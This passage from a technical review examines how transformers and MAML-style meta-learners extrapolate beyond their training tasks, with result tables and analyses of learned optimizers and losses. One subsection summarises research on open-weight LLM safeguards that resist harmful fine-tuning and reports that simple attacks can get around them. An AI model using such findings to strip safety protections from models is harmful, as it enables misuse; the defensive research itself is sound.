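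To extrapolate in these experiments, the transformer had to depart from the Bayesian ideal. A Bayesian predictor trained on a 120° cap assigns zero probability to every task beyond the edge, so for a task near the opposite pole it can at best pick the closest training task. Its squared error would then be at least 0.85, hardly better than the 1.0 from always predicting zero. Goddard and colleagues attribute the better results to the transformers' failure to fit the Bayesian solution. Transformers trained on small caps did use the restriction, and they beat least squares on familiar tasks when given few examples. The earlier example of estimating a mean involved the same trade-off, but here the breadth of training determines how much the learner relies on its prior, and taking more steps afterwards can't change that.

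Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, proved when gap-filling works for a single linear attention layer. With several inputs, the learned step size becomes a matrix $A$:

$$\hat{y} = x_q^{\top} A\, \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i$$

This matrix adapts to the training tasks as well as to the training inputs. Suppose that every training task lies in one $r$-dimensional subspace, as vectors on a flat sheet lie in two of the three dimensions of a room. As the training prompts get longer, $A$ approaches a projection onto that subspace, which deletes whatever part of a task points out of it. For a new task from a subspace tilted by an angle $\theta$, the error approaches

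$$r\sin^2\theta + \sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels. With $r = 5$ and no noise, a tilt of 30° gives an error of 1.25. A tilt of 90° gives 5, the same as always predicting zero, and longer prompts don't help.

If the training tasks come from two perpendicular subspaces instead, $A$ approaches a projection onto everything the two span together. This projection leaves a task halfway between them unchanged, even though no training task was close to it. Kwon and colleagues prove that with $r = 5$ and no noise, training and test prompts of at least 540 examples keep the error below 0.1 at every angle. The result extends to any number of subspaces. They also trained a small GPT-2 transformer on prompts of 150 examples in 20 dimensions, and it matched the theory in both cases. In a nonlinear version, a transformer trained separately on multiples of three cosine curves could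 predict mixtures of them, while one trained on a single cosine could not.

However, training on tasks that span the whole space is not always enough. Even a 15° cap contains ten tasks that span all ten dimensions, yet Goddard and colleagues' transformers still failed outside it. A linear attention layer generalises across the span partly because it is too simple to represent the fact that each training task lies in one subspace or the other. A deep transformer can represent such restrictions, so whether it generalises to the tasks missing from training depends on whether training encourages it to learn which tasks are missing.

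### Tasks that lie beyond the training set

In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) split a 20-dimensional space into two perpendicular halves. They trained a GPT-2-style transformer on inputs from one half and tested it on inputs from the other half and from the whole space. Least squares works equally well on all of these, but the transformer failed outside the training half. The results were very similar when they restricted the task vectors instead of the inputs. They conclude that the network has not learned least squares, gradient descent or any similar rule.

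Kwon and colleagues' theorem for a single subspace predicts this result for the restricted tasks. For the restricted inputs, training contained no information about how to treat ten of the twenty dimensions. The test therefore rules out the idea that transformers rediscover least squares whatever their training data, but it doesn't show what they would learn from more varied data. Goddard and colleagues also varied the inputs, drawing them from caps of different sizes, and saw a similar but noisier threshold at about 105°.

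A harder kind of task shift changes the type of function. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, trained separate GPT-2 models on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, then tested each model on the other two types. With enough examples, each model did about as well as gradient descent restricted to the type of function it was trained on. For instance, a model trained on linear functions predicted quadratic data roughly as a fitted linear function would. Its error also peaked when the number of examples equalled the number of dimensions, as it does in linear regression.

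A single model trained on all three types could draw on any of them. On four new types, including cubic functions and square roots, it did about as well as the best of the three specialised models. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the prediction gives more weight to training tasks that fit the examples well and have inputs similar to the new ones. The variety of types improved the approximation but didn't produce a method for learning cubics. They also report that increasing the variety of tasks within a type didn't help with new types.

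In another of their experiments, more varied training helped a model produce new outputs but not learn a new kind of rule. The model had to calculate $w \cdot x$, round it, and output a code for the result. Each code was a vector from a long table, taken from a position that shifted from prompt to prompt. Models trained on shifts of up to 200 or 1,000 places failed on codes around position 3,000, but a model trained on shifts of up to 2,000 succeeded. Those codes were new to the model but not larger in any useful sense, because they are just entries in a table. When the researchers replaced the linear rule with a quadratic one, the model trained on the most varied codes did no better than the others.

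Naim and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on polynomials with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1, then tested them on the same type of function with coefficients drawn from wider ranges. The table shows the results for straight lines. The relative error is the squared error divided by the average squared label, so always predicting zero would score 1.

| Range of test coefficients | Squared error | Relative error |
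|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 (training range) | 0.000009 | 0.00002 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 0.37 |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 0.65 |

Polynomials up to degree six gave similar curves, and least squares stayed exact throughout. Naim and colleagues call the rise in error a cliff. It looks somewhat milder in relative terms, since a model tested at twice its training range still captures about 98% of the variation in the labels, but the relative error does rise steeply from almost nothing.

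This is also a task shift that a single linear attention layer handles perfectly, because its output is proportional to the labels. The deep transformers lacked this proportionality. When Naim and colleagues multiplied all the labels in a prompt by a constant, the predictions grew more slowly than the labels.

Wider training helped up to a point. A model trained on inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5 had an error of 0.03 at the edge of that range and 1.61 at twice the range. Relative to the size of the labels, the error at twice the training range was about 0.04, compared with 0.02 for the original model. In this one comparison, broader training moved the boundary beyond which errors grow outwards roughly in proportion, but did not remove it. It also raised the error on the original range from 0.000009 to 0.01. Training on values between −100 and 100 produced errors in the thousands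 even on familiar tasks, which Naim and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training on such large numbers.

A model trained on inputs between 0 and 1 did badly on inputs between −1 and 0, so failure doesn't require inputs of larger magnitude.

### Why the learned procedures break down

Naim and colleagues trace part of the failure to the transformer's last step. Most transformers rescale their final activations to a standard size before computing a prediction. This keeps the activations within a fixed region, so the prediction can never exceed some bound $B$, whatever the prompt contains. They prove that such a network can't follow any non-constant polynomial over an unlimited range of inputs, which a consistent learner would have to do given enough data.

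The final rescaling bounds the network's output, but this doesn't explain most of the errors, because the learned procedure is already wrong before that step. When Naim and colleagues trained the network without the rescaling, its error at ten times the training range was 36, compared with 27 for the ordinary network.

Their second explanation is that attention concentrates on a few examples. Softmax weights depend exponentially on the scores. If one of 40 positions scores 1 point higher than the others, which are tied, it gets 6.5% of the attention. If an unfamiliar input makes every score nine times larger, the lead becomes 9 points and that position gets 99.5%, so the network is effectively learning from a single example. Naim and colleagues measured this concentration in the first layer of a trained model as they moved the query further outside its training range. At nine times the range,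 attention was as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over about 1.8 positions.

Spreading the attention out again didn't fix the model. Dividing the attention scores by a constant made the errors worse, and training new models with flatter attention left the errors about the same. Models with linear attention, which has no softmax, also failed, with an error of 30 at ten times the coefficient range. Concentrated attention therefore accompanies the failure and may contribute to it, but it can't be the main cause in every case.

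Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, give an exact account for one softmax layer facing an input shift. Every input in their model is one of $K$ perpendicular unit vectors, called features. The query always repeats a feature from the examples, so the layer only has to find the matching examples and copy their label. The share of attention on the correct feature is

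$$\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha} + \sum e^{\beta}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the score of the matching feature and each $\beta$ is the score of a wrong one. Training raises $\alpha$ and lowers the $\beta$s. Deng and colleagues then replace the training features with new ones and calculate what happens to these scores.

If the new features are perpendicular to all the old ones, every score is zero, so the layer spreads its attention evenly and returns the average of the labels. The paper describes this as no better than random guessing. This is a softmax counterpart of Hill and colleagues' experiment.

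The layer can also fail when the new features span the same space as the old ones. Take two training features, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the layer must learn to separate these two features, but nothing in training makes it respond to the direction they share, $(1, 1)$. Now rotate both by 45°. One new feature points along $(1, 1)$, and by Deng and colleagues' formula, a query with that feature splits its attention evenly between right and wrong examples. The other, along $(-1, 1)$, works as well as the training features. So half the queries fail, even though the rotation adds no new dimensions. Kwon and colleagues' rule that covering the span is enough holds for task vectors in a linear layer but does not carry over to inputs in a softmax layer.

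Deng and colleagues' theory covers only one layer, and the features in a real network are unlikely to be perpendicular. But the theory does identify a cause that adding layers would not obviously remove. Training doesn't determine the network's response where the training loss doesn't depend on that response.

Hill and colleagues looked inside a deeper network for signs that a prompt was unfamiliar. On familiar prompts, the network's internal activity varied mostly along two directions, which stayed the same from one prompt to the next. Unfamiliar prompts lacked this pattern, and its measured strength correlated closely with low error. The network's activity might therefore warn a designer that a task is unusual when the data doesn't show it, though the pattern doesn't explain the failure.

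Naim and colleagues also built one model that extrapolated well. A transformer turned the inputs into 16 features without seeing any labels, and a hand-written ridge regression (least squares with a small penalty on large weights) then fitted the labels. At ten times the training range, its error was 0.08, against 27 for the ordinary transformer, and its relative error was almost the same as on familiar tasks. By construction, scaling the labels scales this model's predictions. A network that ignored the order of the examples but had no attention or final rescaling did worse than the ordinary transformer. For this shift, the improvement came from writing the fitting rule by hand, which the designers could do because they knew which rule suited the problem.

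### Whether filling gaps is extrapolation

Every clear success in these experiments involved a test task with training tasks on several sides of it. Kwon and colleagues' new tasks were mixtures of training tasks. In Goddard and colleagues' experiment, the opposite pole of the sphere lies outside the 120° cap used for training, but it is the sum of two training tasks on opposite edges of the cap. They also report that transformers trained on tasks of length 1 did well on shorter ones, which lie between the training tasks and zero, but report no such success on longer ones. The failures were on test tasks with no training tasks beyond them, because the test tasks had larger coefficients, new dimensions or a different type of function.

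Filling gaps is literally task extrapolation, since the new tasks could not have appeared in training. It is also useful, and exact Bayesian prediction cannot do it. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) distinguishes learning a new task from recovering one seen in training, and gap-filling goes beyond recovery. Consistency is a much stronger property, however. A designer who knows how tasks may vary, and can train on both extremes of each kind of variation, has good reason to expect a black-box learner to handle the combinations in between. These experiments give no reason to expect it to work far past the extremes.

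These studies don't show that a gradient-based meta-learner would do better than a transformer, because none of them included MAML. Hill and colleagues and Naim and colleagues compared transformers mainly with least squares, which already assumes that the function is linear or polynomial. When Wang and colleagues broke that kind of assumption, ordinary gradient descent restricted to the wrong type of function did about as badly as the transformer.

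A decisive experiment would measure how the boundary moves as training becomes more varied. Researchers could train transformers on linear tasks whose weight vectors point in every direction but have length at most $R$, then find the length $L$ at which the relative error passes 1%. They could repeat this with larger values of $R$, which is the simplest way to add variety. If $L/R$ stays constant, as Naim and colleagues' two models loosely suggest, training on larger tasks only moves the boundary in proportion to $R$.

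The more important test would keep $R$ fixed and vary the training tasks in other ways, such as noise level, input size, number of dimensions and type of function. If $L/R$ kept rising as this variety increased, the network would be learning a rule that no longer depended on the size of its training tasks, as Mishra and colleagues' position requires. Training prompts should also vary in length, and test prompts should run from ten examples to several thousand, to show whether the errors outside the range shrink with more data or level off. A MAML learner trained on the same tasks, and allowed as many gradient steps as it could use, would show whether gradient descent also has a boundary.

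## Does gradient descent from a trained starting point stay reliable far from the training tasks

Finn and Levine's design uses the same gradient descent procedure on unfamiliar tasks, so it should not have the kind of boundary that transformers showed on polynomials. In practice, its reliability depends on the step size, the starting weights and the amount of data. Designers usually tune the step size to the training tasks, and the outer loop fits the starting weights to those tasks too.

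### When the step size stops fitting

Take the model $y = \theta x$, where the true slope is $w$, the labels have no noise and every input is either $s$ or $-s$. If the loss is half the mean squared error, its gradient is $s^2(\theta - w)$. One step of size $\alpha$ gives a new slope $\theta'$ with

$$\theta' - w = (1 - \alpha s^2)(\theta - w)$$

The error shrinks only if $\alpha s^2$ is between 0 and 2. Suppose training on inputs of size 1 has produced a step size of $\alpha = 5/6$, as in the earlier example of estimating a mean. At $s = 1$, each step removes five-sixths of the error. The error still shrinks for any $s$ below about 1.55, but at $s = 2$ each step multiplies it by about −2.33, so the estimate overshoots the answer and ends up farther away. After ten steps, the error is about 4,800 times larger. More data would not help, because the factor doesn't depend on the number of examples.

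A smaller step size fixes this. At $s = 2$, a step size of 1/4 gives the exact answer in one step. But the smaller step size slows learning when a task has several inputs of different sizes. Suppose one input has size 2 and another, unrelated input has size 0.1. With a step size of 1/4, the error in the slope for the second input shrinks by only 0.25% per step, so halving it takes 277 steps.

The true slope doesn't appear in the factor, so a steeper line alone causes no trouble for this model. It can cause trouble for a deeper network. If the model is $y = abx$, with two weights in a row, the error surface around any solution with $ab = w$ has a curvature of at least $2|w|s^2$ in its steepest direction. Gradient descent can settle there only if $\alpha|w|s^2$ is below 1. With a step size of 5/6 and inputs of size 1, it can't settle on any slope steeper than 1.2. A task shift can therefore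 cause overshooting, just as an input shift can.

The best step size for adapting can also differ from the best one for training. In *Meta-learning with negative learning rates*, Bernacchia (2021) found that MAML's best inner-loop step size was positive when adapting to a new task but always negative during training, which means that the training steps moved in the direction that increases the loss. A designer therefore has little reason to keep the training step size at test time.

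### What adaptation changes inside MAML

Even when the gradient steps are stable, they may barely change most of the network. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) examined MAML networks trained on miniImageNet, a benchmark of photographs from 100 classes. Each network had a body of four convolutional layers, which turn a picture into a list of features, and a head, the final layer, which uses those features to choose among five classes.

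Raghu and colleagues trained a network with ordinary MAML, then froze its body (every layer but the last) at test time and let gradient descent change only the head (the last layer). Accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. They also compared each layer's activity before and after normal adaptation, on a scale where 1 means identical. The body's layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5. They call this feature reuse, because the network solves new tasks mostly with features it already has.

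A variant called ANIL (almost no inner loop) updates only the head during training as well. It matched MAML closely on photographs with one example per class and did better on Omniglot with 20 characters. Another variant, NIL (no inner loop), removes the head after training and labels each new picture by comparing its features with those of the labelled examples.

| Method | What changes on a new task | One example per class | Five examples per class |
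|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | All weights | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| ANIL | The head | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| NIL | No weights | 48.0% | 62.2% |

A method that takes no gradient steps on the new task did about as well as MAML on this benchmark. MAML's score is therefore evidence that it learned good features, but hardly any evidence about what gradient descent can do on a new task.

Reused features fail when the new task depends on something they leave out. Suppose the body turns a picture $x$ into features $g(x)$, and the head computes $Wg(x)$. If two species of bird differ only in beak shape, and the features don't capture beaks, both species have the same $g(x)$. No choice of $W$ can separate them, however many labelled pictures the head receives. ANIL can never solve such a task, so it isn't consistent. MAML's gradient also reaches the body, so it could in principle learn about beaks. But the body would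 have to change much more than it did in Raghu and colleagues' experiments, which took ten steps of size 0.01, and many other changes would fit five pictures of each species equally well.

Raghu and colleagues tested on new classes from the training datasets, where feature reuse should work best. Some evidence suggests that relying on feature reuse lowers accuracy on other datasets. *Meta-ticket* (2022) discusses BOIL, a variant of MAML whose inner loop updates the network's body but not its head. BOIL did better than both MAML and ANIL when the test images came from a different dataset.

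### MAML against ordinary fine-tuning

If MAML mostly reuses features, a network might get equally useful features from ordinary training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this with a simple baseline in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*. They trained a network to classify all the training photographs at once, froze its body, and trained a new head on the few examples from each new task.

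For the largest shift, Chen and colleagues trained on miniImageNet and tested on CUB, a collection of photographs. *Regression Networks for Meta-Learning Few-Shot Classification* (2019) notes that all 200 CUB classes are birds, while only three of miniImageNet's 64 training classes are, and none of those three appear in CUB. Chen and colleagues also trained on Omniglot without its Latin characters and tested on EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits and English letters.

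Every task had five classes, so guessing would score 20%.

| Training data | Test data | Network | Examples per class | Fine-tuning | MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | miniImageNet | 4 layers | 1 | 42.1% | 46.5% |
| miniImageNet | miniImageNet | 4 layers | 5 | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| miniImageNet | miniImageNet | ResNet-18 | 5 | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| CUB | CUB | 4 layers | 5 | 64.2% | 75.8% |
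| CUB | CUB | ResNet-18 | 5 | 82.9% | 83.5% |
| miniImageNet | CUB | ResNet-18 | 5 | 65.6% | 51.3% |
| Omniglot | EMNIST | 4 layers | 1 | 63.9% | 72.0% |
| Omniglot | EMNIST | 4 layers | 5 | 86.0% | 88.2% |

MAML led within each dataset when the network was small. With the much deeper ResNet-18, fine-tuning won by 14 points on the birds, but it already led by almost 9 points on miniImageNet, so more than half of that gap was there before the shift. MAML kept its lead on the unfamiliar characters, although Chen and colleagues think fine-tuning did badly there because they trained it without altered copies of the images, which usually reduce overfitting. The depth of the network matters at least as much as whether the tasks are familiar, so the results don't support a simple rule that MAML wins on familiar tasks and fine-tuning on unfamiliar ones.

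Fine-tuning a head is also gradient descent on the new task, so its success counts against MAML's starting point, not against updating weights. On the birds, however, MAML also did worse than three methods that update no weights and classify pictures by comparing their features, which scored between 53.1% and 62.0%.

Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn (2023), in *Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques*, look for an explanation in what each method optimises. Ordinary training minimises the loss before adaptation, MAML the loss after it, and Reptile the loss at every step along the way. They illustrate the difference with two tasks that share one parameter $x$. The first task's loss has its minimum at $x = 5$ and the second's at $x = 100, but the second task's loss is nearly flat when $x$ is below 50. Ordinary training gets stuck at the first task's minimum. MAML,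 trained with 25 steps, learns a starting point of about $x = 85$ because it can reach both minima from there, even though the first task's loss at that point is over 8,000.

This is an advantage if later tasks resemble the training tasks and allow the same number of steps. If they don't, MAML's starting point can be poor, and gradient descent from it may not help. Huisman and colleagues also found that the starting point was specific to the amount of data, since training MAML with more examples per class made it worse at learning from a single example.

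Huisman and colleagues then compared the three methods on miniImageNet and CUB, training on each dataset and testing on both, with one example per class. With a four-layer network, MAML did best in all four combinations, including the two that crossed datasets. As the networks got deeper, fine-tuning improved, while MAML's features became less useful for telling many classes apart. They measured this usefulness by freezing each network's body, training a new head on all the test classes at once and recording its accuracy. Fine-tuned networks scored highest on this measure in every combination.

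They conclude that MAML and Reptile specialise in fast learning on familiar tasks, while ordinary training produces broader features that also help elsewhere. This is plausible and fits Mandi and colleagues' results with Reptile, but the evidence from MAML is mixed. Among MAML networks trained on miniImageNet and tested on birds, those with broader features did worse, with a correlation of −0.85. When networks were trained on birds and tested on miniImageNet, those with broader features did better, with a correlation of +0.90. Each correlation comes from 15 networks of three different depths, so it may reflect depth more than broad features.

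### Steps that make a learner worse

MAML's objective doesn't require every task to improve, so a step that helps on average can hurt on some tasks. In the mean-estimation example, the best single step increases the expected error when the true mean is within about 0.38 of the starting estimate, as it is for almost three in ten training tasks.

Deleu and Bengio (2018), in *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, found that adaptation can also hurt performance in simulated robots. They trained MAML on the half-cheetah and the ant with different target speeds, then measured the return before and after one gradient step based on about 20 episodes. The step usually helped, but it clearly lowered the return for target speeds between 0.6 and 1.1 on the half-cheetah and between 0.6 and 1.6 on the ant. Both intervals overlapped the training range.

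The starting policy already did best at these speeds, so it had little room to improve. A policy gradient estimated from 20 episodes is also noisy, and near the best policy the noise can outweigh the true gradient. Deleu and Bengio suggest that the starting policy had specialised too much in these speeds. They proposed an outer-loop constraint to make improvement likely on most tasks, but it did not noticeably reduce the problem in their early experiments.

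Outside the training range, one gradient step on 20 episodes improved the return by a mostly constant amount, while the return itself fell with distance from that range. This is a mixed result for Finn and Levine. The step helped on unfamiliar speeds, but its gain didn't grow enough to make up for the increasingly poor starting point.

*Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a more worrying pattern in a simulated humanoid that had to run in different directions. Many of the tasks that got worse after adaptation were ones the policy was already doing badly on. The paper's method, which changes how often each task appears in training, did not fix this. Designers therefore can't assume that adaptation does harm only on tasks the policy already does well.

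### Starting points trained to resist learning

The outer loop can also search for starting weights from which gradient descent does badly. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell, Finn and colleagues, 2022) reversed MAML in this way to let developers publish a model that other people could not easily retrain for a harmful purpose. The outer loop simulated fine-tuning on an unwanted task, then changed the starting weights to increase the loss after fine-tuning while preserving performance on a desired task.

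The experiment used a very small language model that read professional biographies with the pronouns replaced. The wanted task was to identify each person's profession, and the unwanted one was to identify their gender. Training simulated only 16 steps of fine-tuning, but even after up to 1,000 steps and a search over 50 combinations of settings, the model did only about as well on the unwanted task as a network with random weights. A simpler method, which removed information about gender without simulating later fine-tuning, had no apparent effect.

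The model had lost its head start on the unwanted task, but it could still learn as much from the data by gradient descent as a new network would. This shows that an outer loop can remove all the benefit of earlier training on a chosen task, and that later gradient descent may not recover that benefit within a realistic budget. The result is compatible with consistency, which allows a slow start.

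Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied a similar idea to larger language models. Their safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in tests against up to 26 attacks. An earlier version simply maximised the attacker's loss, which rose in the first few steps and then quickly fell. Changing the outer loop's objective made the resistance last longer. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker won't use a large fraction of the computation used for the original training, so they make no claim about unlimited fine-tuning.

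Such resistance is hard to build. *SOPHON* (2024), which also trains models not to learn chosen tasks, reports that directly inverting existing meta-learning methods is not enough, partly because the training is unstable and can damage performance on the original task. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that simple methods could get around safeguards of this kind without any fine-tuning. These safeguards therefore offer weaker protection, but the result doesn't test whether gradient descent can recover.

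These experiments show that an outer loop can find bad starting points. Ordinary MAML training doesn't aim for them, but nothing in its objective penalizes a starting point that is bad for tasks it never samples.

### What the bounds for shifted tasks guarantee

Mathematical bounds might offer a firmer guarantee than experiments. Most bounds for meta-learning, including those in *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization* (2025), limit the gap between the loss on the training tasks and the expected loss over the distribution those tasks came from. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026; first released in 2025) allows the test tasks to come from a different distribution.

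With $n$ independent training tasks and $m$ independent examples in each, Liu's bound for supervised learning is

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2 D} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 I_\theta}{nm}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 \sum_i I_i}{nm}}$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training and test data, which measures how much the two distributions differ. $I_\theta$ measures how much information the meta-trained parameters contain about the training data, and $I_i$ does the same for the parameters adapted to task $i$. The bound assumes that the loss is sub-Gaussian, meaning extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Squared error can violate this assumption because the square of a normally distributed error has heavier tails.

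More tasks and more examples can shrink the two terms that contain $nm$, but not the mismatch term, $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 D}$. Suppose the loss is always between 0 and 1, so that $\sigma$ is at most 1/2, and the training and test data are normal with variance 1 and means $d$ apart. Then $D = d^2/2$, and with $\sigma = 1/2$ the mismatch term is $d/2$. When the means are two standard deviations apart, the bound on the gap is at least 1, which is uninformative because a loss between 0 and 1 can't produce a larger gap. For noise-free sine curves with amplitudes outside the training range, $D$ is infinite.

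Liu's version for reinforcement learning splits the mismatch into differences in starting states, in how the environment responds to actions, and in rewards, which could help a designer see which kind of shift matters most. Liu acknowledges that the divergence can be unbounded and gives another bound that avoids the mismatch term. However, that bound applies only to tests on a subset of the training tasks, which involve no extrapolation. The bound also suggests that adding many loosely related training tasks may not help.

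None of this guarantees recovery. The bounds limit the gap between two losses, so a learner that does equally badly on training and test tasks satisfies them. The main bound also covers any rule that turns a task's data into adapted parameters, so it gives no reason to prefer gradient descent. Liu analyses one gradient-based algorithm separately, but the general result does not show whether that algorithm's error on an unfamiliar task would shrink to zero with more data.

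### The defence from larger budgets and better step sizes

Defenders of gradient descent can reply that most of these failures come from taking too few steps, or steps of the wrong size. Overshooting is the easiest to fix, and the fix doesn't require knowing whether the task is unusual. The learner can check whether its loss on the supplied examples fell after a step, and halve the step size if it didn't. At $s = 2$ in the linear example, one halving is enough, because a step size of 5/12 shrinks the error by a third with each step.

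Chen and colleagues' results also support the reply. When they gave MAML 100 gradient steps instead of a few, its accuracy improved substantially, especially on the birds. They conclude that MAML had fallen behind fine-tuning because it adapted too little. MAML also recovered almost completely on unfamiliar cheetah speeds when Xiong and colleagues gave it large budgets. The harm that Deleu and Bengio measured after one step therefore need not last.

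Extra gradient steps can't supply missing information. Once a network fits five pictures of each bird perfectly, more training on the same pictures won't show which features matter. A reinforcement learner that never finds a reward has no policy gradient, whatever its step size. And if MAML needs as much data to solve an unfamiliar task as a network trained from scratch, its reliability comes from gradient descent alone, not from the trained starting point.

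To settle this, researchers would need to compare starting points while varying both the distance from the training tasks and the amount of data. They could start the same network from MAML's weights, from ordinary pretraining and from random weights, then train each version on tasks such as sine curves of increasing amplitude, with five to 100,000 examples per task. They would need to choose the step size and number of steps for each version using held-out data from the new task, so that no method is limited to settings fitted to the training range.

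If MAML's error fell as low as the random network's at every distance, its starting weights would do no lasting harm, and the number of examples they saved would show how far from training they remained useful. If the error levelled off higher, the starting weights would be causing harm that a larger budget could not undo. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Huisman and colleagues tested more than five examples per class, and five is too few to tell these outcomes apart. Xiong and colleagues used large budgets, but only on reinforcement-learning tasks, where poor exploration can also keep a learner from recovering.

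## How much of the update rule can be learned before extrapolation suffers

MAML's outer loop learns the initial parameters for gradient descent but doesn't change the update rule. Other meta-learners still compute the gradient on a new task but learn part of the computation that comes before or after it. Comparing these methods helps show which hand-designed parts of the inner loop matter for extrapolation.

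### Which stage the outer loop learns

In an ordinary training step, the network makes predictions, a loss function scores them, backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss for every weight, and an optimizer turns each gradient into a weight change.

Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a fixed step size. A learned optimizer replaces this multiplication with a small network that takes a weight's gradient, usually along with running averages of its past gradients and the weight's current value, and outputs the change to that weight. The same network handles every weight, so it can train models of any size. The outer loop uses it to train many models and adjusts the network to lower their loss.

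A learned loss replaces the scoring stage. It takes the learner's recent experience and current outputs and returns a single number. Backpropagation computes the gradient of that number, and an ordinary optimizer uses the gradient to update the learner's parameters.

Learned reinforcement-learning rules can also determine what an agent should predict. Hand-written algorithms often train an agent to predict its future reward and use the prediction to judge its actions. Learned Policy Gradient (LPG; Oh and colleagues, 2020) gives the agent a vector to predict without specifying what the vector means. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes LPG as a rule that processes a stretch of experience backwards. Its inputs at each time step include the reward, the probability the agent gave to its action, and the agent's prediction vectors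 for the current and next states. It outputs a new target for the vector and a number for how strongly to encourage the action, and gradient descent uses both to update the agent.

### A learned loss on unfamiliar robots

Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives*, tested whether a loss learned on some simulated robots could train others. Their system, MetaGenRL, uses an LSTM as the loss. The LSTM reads an episode backwards, so it has already processed the consequences of an action when it reaches the action itself. At each time step it receives the reward, the action taken, the action the current policy would take, the time, and estimates of future reward. Its outputs add up to the loss $L_\alpha$, where $\alpha$ stands for the LSTM's weights. The policy's weights $\phi$ then take a gradient step:

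$$\phi' = \phi - \nabla_\phi L_\alpha$$

The outer loop improves the loss using a critic $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$. The outer loop adjusts $\alpha$ to raise the critic's estimate for the actions the updated policy $\phi'$ would take. In a new environment, $\alpha$ stays fixed and the loss trains a randomly initialized policy for a million time steps.

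The environments were half-cheetah, Hopper (a one-legged robot), and Lunar Lander (a simulated spacecraft). The comparison included RL², EPG (another learned loss), and two hand-written algorithms, PPO and DDPG. The table shows average returns. An asterisk marks environments not used in training.

| Learner | Training environments | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGenRL | Half-cheetah, Hopper | 2,185 | 2,439 | 18* |
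| EPG | Half-cheetah, Hopper | −571 | 20 | −540* |
| RL² | Half-cheetah, Hopper | 5,180 | 289 | −479* |
| MetaGenRL | Half-cheetah, Lunar Lander | 2,552 | 2,363* | 258 |
| EPG | Half-cheetah, Lunar Lander | −701 | 8* | −707 |
| RL² | Half-cheetah, Lunar Lander | 2,218 | 5* | 283 |
| PPO | None | 1,455 | 1,894 | 187 |
| DDPG (improved version) | None | 8,315 | 2,718 | 288 |

MetaGenRL transferred well to Hopper, where it beat PPO, while RL² collected almost no reward. MetaGenRL transferred less well to Lunar Lander, where it scored far below PPO.

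RL² was at a disadvantage because its weights stayed frozen in the new environment while MetaGenRL trained a policy for a million steps. Xiong and colleagues later showed that updating RL²'s weights narrows this kind of performance gap. RL² also trained on only two environments, and it did badly on Hopper even though Hopper was one of them.

MetaGenRL needed even less variety. A loss learned on Lunar Lander alone trained Hopper to a return of 2,717 and the half-cheetah to 4,366. Kirsch and colleagues attribute this partly to the separation between loss and policy. The loss has about 15,000 weights, compared with 384,000 in the policy and critic, and it can affect the policy only through a gradient. It also never receives the robot's observations, so it cannot encode what a particular sensor reading means. Adding environments did not reliably help. A loss trained on four robots scored −148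 on Lunar Lander.

EPG's results show that learning a loss does not ensure transfer. EPG used evolution instead of gradients in its outer loop, and it failed even in its training environments after a billion steps of experience. MetaGenRL uses a hand-written rule to learn its estimates of future reward. When Kirsch and colleagues removed those estimates from the loss's inputs, new policies made no meaningful progress, even on the half-cheetah task used in training.

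A meta-learner can also leave the reinforcement-learning algorithm unchanged and learn only the reward it receives. Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, trained an LSTM to produce rewards for PPO on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks. With 4,000 steps of practice, agents succeeded more often with the learned rewards than with detailed hand-designed ones. But this result comes from tests on new positions within a familiar kind of task, so it provides little evidence about extrapolation.

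*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh et al., Nature, 2025) provides stronger evidence of transfer. Its rule, learned from the experience of many agents across many complex environments, beat all existing rules on the Atari games and several leading algorithms on benchmarks not used to discover it. Like LPG, the rule outputs targets for the agent's policy and predictions, and backpropagation then computes the weight changes. Much of a rule can therefore be learned and still transfer, if training is broad and backpropagation is kept.

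### Indifference to the order of inputs and outputs

Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, suggest why keeping backpropagation helps. Let $w_{ab}$ be the weight from input $a$ to output $b$ in one layer. Backpropagation changes it by

$$\Delta w_{ab} = -\alpha\, x_a\, \delta_b$$

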